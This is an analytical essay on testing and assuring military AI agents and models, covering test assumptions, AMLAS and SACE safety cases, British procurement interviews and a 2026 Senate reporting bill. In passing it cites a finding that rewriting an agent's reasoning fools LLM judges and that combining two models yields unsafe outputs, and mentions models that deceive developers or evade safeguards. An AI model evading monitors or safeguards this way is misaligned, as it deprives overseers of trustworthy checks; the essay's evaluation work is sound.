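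Agents are already common in the department's everyday work. By May, its GenAI.mil platform had deployed more than 60,000 agents, including some that give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Stanley told Congress that the platform had over 1.2 million users and had trained more than 30,000 people. By those figures, only about one user in 40 had received the training.

### What military tests take for granted

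Richard and colleagues begin with Agent Network's promise of rigorous testing and ask how much confidence current methods can justify. They screened 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document specified what testers examine, at what stage, and against what criterion. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test and identified eight assumptions in four groups.

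| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | It combines tools and steps in ways nobody listed |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources as it works |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are known before use | New tools and agents can join later |
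| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory can change behaviour without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It changes priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that nobody specified |
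| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | It acts quickly, changes over time and delegates work |

The first assumption fails in one of their examples, in which an agent recommends how to move military units. One recommendation transfers a maintenance unit between support areas, while another removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who put both in the class "unit reassignments" might sample only the harmless one.

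Long tasks create a problem even for an agent that rarely errs on a single step. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, errors are independent, and the agent never recovers from one, the chance of completing 50 steps correctly is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

Real agents sometimes detect their mistakes and sometimes build on them, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Testers have to measure it by running agents on whole tasks.

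Testing models separately can also mislead. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), whom Richard and colleagues cite, found that an attacker could get unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, compared with less than 3 per cent using either model alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it is a good reason for testers to attack the assembled system as well as its parts.

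### A passed test at sea

In another scenario from the review, an agent maintains a shared map of ships for a naval task group. It decides which sensors and allied reports to consult, and each watch hands the map to the next. The following details are invented.

The navy runs 3,000 independent trials. In each one, the agent starts with an empty memory, reads reports that the testers have prepared and labels one ship. It makes no mistakes, which rules out an error rate above 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The navy accepts the agent and deploys it at sea.

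1. At 02:00 the agent sees a faint radar track, guesses that it is a fishing boat, and stores the guess in its memory.
2. At 04:00 a new officer takes over. The map shows a fishing boat, with nothing to indicate that the label is a guess.
3. At 05:00 the agent decides where it needs more information. It sees no gap around the fishing boat, so it asks an aircraft to look elsewhere.
4. At 06:00 the "fishing boat" launches a missile.

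The test results are still correct, but they show only that the agent can label a ship from the testers' reports when it has no earlier guesses to rely on. The navy needed to know whether the map would be right after several watches, when the agent had chosen its own reports and reused its own conclusions. No retest was due, because the model and software had not changed.

The navy could instead run simulated patrols lasting several days. This would be a much better test, but all the labels in one patrol depend on the same memory, so each patrol is closer to one trial than to thousands. Thirty patrols without a serious error would rule out only the possibility that such errors occur in more than about 10 per cent of patrols.

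### The claims that can still be supported

Richard and colleagues replace the broad claim that an agent is reliable with ten narrower claims and look for methods that could provide evidence for each.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trusted only for a stated role and context | Scenarios sampled from that context | War is harder to describe in advance than road traffic |
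| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good answer | Review of every step | Review is slow, and automated judges make mistakes |
| A checker tests high-consequence actions against rules first | Software between the model and its tools | Mission goals are often too vague to become rules |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs and monitoring | A good average can hide instability |
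| They can trace a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and altered memories | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on an error in time | Tests that trace and repair affected records | Harm can occur before the correction spreads |
| Evidence about the parts is confirmed for the whole | Tests of different team structures | The number of combinations grows quickly |
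| Testers can observe and test messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | The methods are new |
| They can trace a team's failure to its origin | Deliberately inserted faults | Checks catch garbled messages more easily than plausible false ones |
| They can detect unexpected abilities or goals | Monitoring of the whole team | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The researchers think four kinds of narrow claim are recoverable if the methods mature. The first limits the mission. For example, the navy might claim that the agent keeps an accurate map in particular waters, for up to 12 hours, using six named sources. This adds limits on time and information to the operational design domain. It is easier to test than a claim about "maritime awareness", but the enemy can still do something the testers did not include.

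Judging an agent's whole sequence of actions can expose an answer that was right by luck, as when the naval agent labels a ship correctly after consulting an aircraft that was nowhere near the ship. Since people can't review every step of every run, some testers use another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, can raise such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They sensibly reserve automated judges for exploration and sorting cases, not for certification.

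Enforceable limits are the most familiar of the four because they work like run-time monitors. A conventional program checks each action before the agent can carry it out. It could, for example, block any target nomination unless an analyst had confirmed the building's use from imagery less than 90 days old. The program can check the imagery's date without understanding the image, but it could not reliably enforce a rule such as "do not propose schools". The date rule might have caught the outdated record in Minab, if planners had not overridden it.

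To measure variation between runs, testers repeat the same task with the same model, tools, settings and starting memory. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks ten times each and succeeds in 90 per cent of runs. It may fail once on every task, or it may always succeed on 18 tasks and always fail on two. In the second case, a commander could stop using it for those two tasks. Variation between runs can also be large enough to hide the effect of a design change. The review also cites a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than this variation.

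### Why evidence needs an expiry date and an owner

An agent that keeps a memory of its work gradually becomes different from the one testers examined. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding such an agent as a continuing decision, and want the supporting evidence to expire under conditions officials set in advance. For the naval agent, these could be the end of a fixed period, a new data source, a new model or a sudden rise in corrections by officers.

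A named person must also be responsible for the evidence and, when it lapses, must order a retest, restrict the agent or withdraw it. Otherwise the agent will probably stay in use, since everyone on the ship depends on it and nobody has the job of turning it off.

The owner of an agent can spot changes by keeping a frozen copy of the accepted version, with its original memory, and giving it a sample of the live agent's tasks. If their outputs begin to differ, the owner investigates, because the live agent may have deteriorated or may have learned something useful about the area. Nobody has yet established how large a difference should trigger a retest. Updating the frozen copy automatically is risky because slow deterioration can then look normal.

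Maven may soon provide a real case of model replacement. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over limits on the use of Claude. The label, which Anthropic has challenged in court, requires defence suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. CSIS reports that Palantir calls its software model-agnostic, meaning it can run with different models. That makes Claude easier to replace, but evidence about its sequences of actions and its variation between runs would not apply to the new model, even if users saw the same screen.

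### How far to trust the review

The review's reasoning is persuasive, but Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and tests, without testing a fielded agent. Classified or informal practice may already fill some of the gaps. Many of the proposed remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The researchers chose their dozen or so interviewees through personal contacts. They share their data set only on request, so readers can't easily check how they counted and sorted the 240 practices.

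The largest omission is human supervision, and the department's assurances about Agent Network depend heavily on it. Approval rates alone are poor evidence of good supervision, because they rise both when a system improves and when operators approve recommendations out of habit. The researchers want testers to record how often operators reject recommendations, and why.

A smaller staff can also quickly run out of time to review what the software produces. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000, according to CSIS. If 20 people had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, they would have less than half an hour of staff time for each, even if everyone worked all 24 hours. This is not an estimate of what happened with the Iranian targets, many of which planners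 may have checked before the war.

### Can AMLAS cover a general model?

AMLAS assumes that developers train a component for one task. Suppose the maker of the imaginary drone replaced its detector with a general model that can describe any picture. The army could still complete the first two stages, because they concern the drone's task and the errors it can tolerate. It couldn't complete the next two because, as with other bought-in components, it probably couldn't see the training data or the development log. Even if it could, it would find that the developer hadn't chosen the data to represent armoured vehicles over farmland.

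The army could still verify the model, but it would need pictures that the model had never seen. Footage filmed after the model's release would be safer than old pictures from the internet, which the model may have trained on. With enough new footage, the army could estimate the model's error rate for this one task, then test the model in the drone much as before. But it would lack most of the evidence about how the model was made, which Britain's aviation regulator says testing cannot replace.

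York's *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) keeps AMLAS for models with a specific purpose and adds a separate argument for general-purpose ones. The new argument relies on evaluations, independent audits and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). A wider argument about the whole system, based on SACE, and another about ethics connect these claims to how the model is actually used. This structure is sensible because the same model can be harmless in an office and dangerous in a targeting cell. However, the argument for general-purpose models is much less developed than AMLAS, and Habli and colleagues describe the templates available for it as preliminary.

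Many of those templates come from work on the safety of the most advanced models. Some use an "inability" argument, that a model lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how to judge confidence in such cases. An inability argument might reassure a ministry that a model can't design a biological weapon, but it is little use for targeting, because the ministry buys the model for its ability to help find targets.

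*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that many of these cases start too late, because they justify releasing a finished model mainly on the grounds that tests found no dangerous behaviour. The safety argument for an aircraft engine includes tests, but also relies on decisions made throughout its design. The paper sketches a case in Goal Structuring Notation for two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. The case uses evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring. A developer could complete such a case, but a ministry would need the developer's records and would have to add hazards of its own, such as choosing the wrong target.

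*What's Your Context*, by the same three researchers (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025), comes closer to the buyer's problem. It extends the BIG argument for engineers who put closed-source general models into safety-critical systems. It sets out what to consider in both the model's development and its use, but many of the problems it describes remain open.

For now, a ministry could probably build a reasonable assurance case for a general model that does one narrow task. The ministry would need to keep the model at one version, test it on new data, use a checker to restrict its actions, and treat the evidence as expired when the supplier changes the model. The evidence could expire often if the department applies its 30-day rule for new models. An agent with an open-ended task is much harder, because the ministry can't write the requirements that the first two stages of AMLAS need.

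### The October 2026 Senate bill

Two US senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, want to make suppliers disclose more. Their bill is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes its main duties for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more:

- They would report on their security practices, who can access a model's weights and training, and any unauthorised access or sabotage.
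- They would also report past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted autonomously without a prompt.
- At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete.
- They would report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of discovery.
- They would report material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

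The bill was still a proposal on 8 October 2026, when Vincent reported on it. If it became law, the defense secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations.

The reports would help with the part of the assurance case that buyers can't produce themselves. They would not show how well a model performs a particular military task, and the threshold could exclude a small company that builds agents on someone else's model. They may be most useful for deciding when existing evidence should expire. If a supplier reported that its model had evaded a safeguard, the owners of systems that use the model could restrict those systems until testers had checked whether the same thing could happen there. The department would first need a list of which model version each system uses.

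## Where do academic and official practice differ, and why?

Researchers and officials can disagree about whether anyone has assured a particular drone. They often have different questions in mind, and the table shows how each side tends to answer them.

| Question | Common answer in research | Common answer in official practice |
|---|---|---|
| What needs assurance? | A component or a single system | A capability for a mission, though many tests cover only the model |
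| How much risk is acceptable? | A figure that someone else supplies | Whatever a named official accepts in the case at hand |
| Is there an enemy? | Often not, or one who makes only small changes to a picture | Yes, and the enemy adapts |
| Who sees the data? | Developers, independent verifiers and ideally outside reviewers | The supplier, and cleared staff if the contract allows it |
| Who has to prove what? | The developer has to show that the system is safe enough | Usually the supplier, but under time pressure it can be whoever wants more tests |
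| How long is evidence valid? | Until conditions set in advance no longer hold | Until someone declares a change |

### An instance of each difference

AMLAS covers the imaginary drone's detector and York's SACE covers the whole drone, but neither covers the unit that flies it. A commander wants to know whether a unit with ten of these drones will find an armoured column before it reaches a bridge, which also depends on batteries, radio links and how tired the operators are. Officials don't always test the mission either. Britain's AI Model Arena compares suppliers' models, and Knack and colleagues warn that AI built into a platform or a network of systems is hard to test this way.

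Neither side gives a figure for acceptable risk. York leaves it to domain experts or regulators, while the MOD leaves it to judgement in each project. One official told Knack and colleagues that the armed forces take huge risks on the battlefield and have a process for doing so, but added, "I don't know how we apply that to models."

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires tests against an enemy who adapts, whereas in York's worked example nobody is trying to hide the stop signs. An enemy who adapts can push the error rate well above the one measured in trials. Suppose a detector misses 1 per cent of vehicles because 1 per cent happen to carry a certain kind of net. If the enemy notices and puts the net on half of its vehicles, the miss rate rises to about 50 per cent, however many trials supported the earlier figure. Researchers who study attacks on neural networks assume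 an enemy, but often one who alters each pixel only slightly.

AMLAS requires verification data that the developers have never seen, but in defence the independent tester may not have access to the data. Knack and colleagues report that assurance companies often have limited access to training data and to information about how the armed forces will use a system. Buyers may also have to choose among companies and staff with security clearance, which can rule out the people best able to test the detector.

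In an assurance case, the developer carries the burden of proof, and a gap in the argument leaves the claim unsupported. British aviation developers carry a similar burden. In the United States, Hegseth has come close to reversing that burden. He promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University, and listed test and evaluation barriers among the obstacles. A tester who wants another month may now have to justify the delay. The burden can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, because some organisations assume that any system they buy has already been assured.

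Officials usually retest after a declared change, such as a new software release. Richard and colleagues describe another country's system joining a coalition network and bringing its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation. The certified list of connections is immediately out of date, even if nobody has altered the tested software. Researchers therefore want some evidence to expire sooner, while officials worry more about having to repeat tests too often. CSIS cites a 2025 finding by the European Defence Agency that military AI needs updates too frequently to go through full qualification each time.

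### What 15 interviews found

Knack and colleagues, from the Turing Institute's security centre (CETaS) and Imperial College London, give one of the few accounts of how people inside British defence see AI assurance. Between August and October 2025 they reviewed government guidance and held 15 interviews, mostly with officials and companies, about defence, national security and policing.

Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence assesses safety, performance and legality in general, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "in an exploratory phase". One said that people in defence see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and value it less than delivery. An interviewee thought national security organisations generally did AI assurance well. These organisations adopted AI early, when few outside companies offered assurance, and had the skills to build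 their own teams.

The companies that sell assurance face several obstacles:

- Official guidance is often too general for them to know what they are marking a system against.
- Without certification, a good company has trouble showing that it is better than a bad one.
- Contracts are short, so a company may train staff for a pilot project that never leads to further work.
- Some companies specialise in the most advanced models, while defence also needs to assure many simpler ones.

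Buyers disagree about what "assurance" means. Some use it for narrow technical tests, while others include law and ethics. They may not know what evidence they can ask a supplier for. Many lack realistic test sites, and much of the British money for autonomy will not arrive until 2027. Some also distrust outside testers, and one interviewee objected to a process entirely "outside of Crown control".

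These obstacles reinforce one another. A ministry that can't tell good assurance from bad will probably buy little of it, and companies that sell little have no reason to prepare for defence work.

Fifteen interviews can reveal that a problem exists, but they can't measure how common it is. Suppose one person in five in the field would mention a certain problem. The chance that none of 15 randomly chosen people mentions it is

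0.8^15 ≈ 0.035

The study is therefore unlikely to have missed many widespread problems. But if eight of the 15 interviewees had mentioned a particular problem, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 79 per cent. The uncertainty is greater than that range suggests, because Knack and colleagues chose the interviewees deliberately and spread them across three sectors. The three unflattering descriptions of AI assurance in defence come from just two interviews and a focus group.

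Other evidence supports this. The MOD's own senior officers for responsible AI reported a shortage of qualified people, and the UK Parliament's defence committee found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric on AI and the reality. These sources may partly reflect the same officials' views, so they may not be fully independent. Together they are still good evidence that AI assurance in British defence was immature in autumn 2025. They don't show which obstacle matters most, or whether other countries are in the same position. Knack and colleagues call their work a "snapshot", and they did it before the Model Arena went live.

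### Secrecy, skills, contracts and careers

Lugo and Davis invented a targeting programme partly because outsiders may be unable to get the internal documents and interviews needed to study real ones. Secrecy also means that if a ministry runs an excellent trial but classifies the report, outsiders cannot check it for mistakes or build on it.

Secrecy is probably not the main reason for weak assurance, though. Intelligence agencies are at least as secretive as the armed forces, but if the interviewee was right, they assure AI better because they hired skilled people early. Not everything has to stay secret, either. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has released the code of its tool Bailo without having to release the models or the data. Bailo stores models with their model cards and supports a technical review and a policy review of each model.

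The shortage of skills affects buyers as well as testers. The MOD has developed a course called "How to buy AI", and the first recruits joined a separate programme for specialist buyers in March 2025. CSIS thinks this is too little for the number of purchases ahead. It wants basic training for every procurement officer, because suppliers increasingly put AI into products they sell for another purpose. An officer who thinks the army is buying a camera may not notice that it contains a detector, and so won't ask for evidence about the detector.

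Better-trained buyers still need contracts that let them act. The American rules that Lugo and Davis examined help a team negotiate rights to training data but set no standard for its labels. The army could own all the drone's training pictures and still find that a third of the labels were wrong. In Britain, CSIS proposes separate contracts for outside companies to test and monitor AI. That would help only if the original supplier's contract gave those companies access to the model and permission to retest it.

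Academic careers explain part of the remaining difference. Researchers on assurance cases tend to publish new notations and automated tools, and test them on showcase examples quite unlike industry's own cases. They write much less about how to build a case for a real product and keep it up to date. A new method makes a better journal article than another trial of an old one, although the trial might be more useful to a programme office. Companies add to the problem by keeping their cases under nondisclosure agreements. Some researchers recognise the weakness. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), researchers at York asked how to appraise the evidence behind safety cases and how to get better answers.

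### Officials' objections and researchers' replies

Officials rarely publish criticisms of particular research methods, so outsiders have to infer some of their objections from the methods officials use and the priorities they set.

Many of the methods come from civil safety, and none of the three published applications of AMLAS is a weapon. Researchers can argue that the methods also suit military use, because military aviation already relies on an industry standard for conventional software, and keeping test data away from developers is as sensible for a tank detector as for a medical one. Their argument is weaker for deliberate deception, because an enemy's future deceptions are much harder to sample than future weather conditions.

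A programme manager could also complain that researchers test their methods on toy problems. The object detector in the 2026 verification competition, for example, worked on pictures far smaller than a frame of drone video. Researchers often use small public problems because they can't get operational data. A ministry could help by releasing old footage of retired vehicles, or by letting cleared researchers work on current footage in its laboratories. Even with more data, some proof methods would still be too slow for large networks.

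The most serious objection is that safety researchers write little about the consequences of not fielding a system. Hegseth's January memo is the clearest official statement of this view. He wants officials to manage cycle time and adoption rates "as decisive variables" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). AMLAS and SACE help a team argue that a system is safe enough, but a team could follow both without comparing the system with what soldiers would otherwise use.

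Researchers should concede that a fixed safety limit can do harm. Suppose human spotters wrongly identify three in every 1,000 civilian vehicles as targets, the drone's detector does so for two, and the safety requirement allows one. If the army rejects the drone for failing the requirement, it keeps relying on the spotters, who make more mistakes.

They can also reply that the comparison has to include how much the army would use the new system. If the spotters see 1,000 civilian vehicles a week and the drones see 20,000, the spotters make three wrong proposals and the drones make 40, despite their lower error rate. An official who wants to argue that delay is worse needs these figures too, and they come from tests. Knack and colleagues also argue that good assurance speeds up adoption by giving organisations confidence in what they buy. That is plausible, but their study of 15 interviews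 can't show that it happens.

### Who pays, and who marks the homework?

Defence ministries fund much of the research that evaluates them. Goussac and Boulanin wrote their report for SIPRI with money from the Canadian defence department and the Dutch defence ministry. The Turing Institute's own Defence and Security Programme supported Powell and Oswald. Other funders have interests as well. An Imperial College centre that studies how to make the British economy more competitive supported the interview study, whose title presupposes that the assurance market should grow.

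Funding probably influences researchers' questions more than their findings. For example, it may encourage them to study how a ministry should assure a weapon instead of whether it should buy one. Goussac and Boulanin are a partial exception, because they want states to ask whether they need a military AI system at all and whether an alternative without AI would do. Funding doesn't make a finding wrong, but readers can check for influence by asking whether the funder could block publication and whether anyone else can see the data.

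The field is also small. Di Cooke wrote the CSIS brief on British procurement and co-wrote the review by Richard and colleagues, so agreement between the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The minutes of the AI Ethics Advisory Panel (2025), which advises the MOD, list a senior engineer from BAE Systems, an Oxford professor who is also an ethics fellow of the MOD's research laboratory, and the director of a campaign group called Article 36. A single interest is less likely to dominate a mixed panel like this than one made up only of suppliers or only of academics, though the ministry still decides what to do with the panel's advice.

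Suppliers who test their own products have a more direct conflict of interest. Interviewees told Knack and colleagues that vendors who vouch for their own safety are marking their own homework. The supplier doesn't even have to falsify a result. A component with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If the supplier runs ten such series and reports only a clean one, the chance of having one to report is

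1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

A buyer can guard against this by requiring the supplier to register each series of tests in advance and hand over all the results. The buyer can also repeat the test on data the supplier has never seen.

Outside testers may not be independent either. A company hoping for the next testing contract may hesitate to fail a product the ministry badly wants, and the ministry's own testers work for the organisation that wants to field it. British police forces sent their facial recognition software to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted the work to a private company. Such an arrangement puts some distance between the tester and the user, but the user should still find out who did the test and who could see a bad result.

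### Would SIPRI's recommendations close the gaps?

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states change their procurement processes to put their legal duties and AI principles into effect, publish what they expect of suppliers, and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI.

One proposed first step in changing procurement is for states to refer explicitly to their AI commitments in their buying rules. This would take little effort, but on its own it would achieve only a mention, the lowest degree of uptake. International talks could give states a common vocabulary and let them learn from each other's mistakes. Talks would do less to reduce secrecy, since a ministry that hides its test results from its own universities is unlikely to share them with other states.

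Publishing expectations is the most useful of the three, because suppliers could design for concrete specifications from the start. It would help with each of the main causes but would not eliminate any of them.

| Cause of the gap | How published expectations would help | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Researchers would know what kind of evidence a ministry wants | Operational data, and outside review of the results |
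| Scarce skills | Buyers could start from a common list of questions | People who can tell a good answer from a bad one |
| Weak contracts | Programme offices could copy the wording into tenders | Signed rights to data, models and retesting |
| Academic rewards | Researchers could aim at a known need | Credit for testing and maintaining existing methods |

An official might object that published error limits would help the enemy. If the army announced that its drone had to find only 70 per cent of vehicles under nets, the enemy would learn that nets were worth buying. The ministry could avoid this by publishing the kind of evidence it requires and giving sensitive values only to cleared bidders. For example, it could publicly require separate error rates for each terrain, errors counted per vehicle and 95 per cent confidence. Even without the sensitive values, these requirements would rule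 out a supplier who tested on a million similar frames and reported one average.

Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) has made some progress in telling suppliers what assurance it expects. It kept the assurance questions in *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) internal, but Whittaker considers its later AI Practitioner's Handbook an important indication to suppliers of what the MOD expects. CSIS still wants published minimum levels of assurance. The MOD could find out whether the handbook helps by comparing how many bids before and after its publication include evidence that an independent team could check.

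Goussac and Boulanin recognise that even very clear expectations can't replace that independent team. Without one, a ministry that publishes a detailed list of required evidence may end up choosing the supplier who is best at paperwork.
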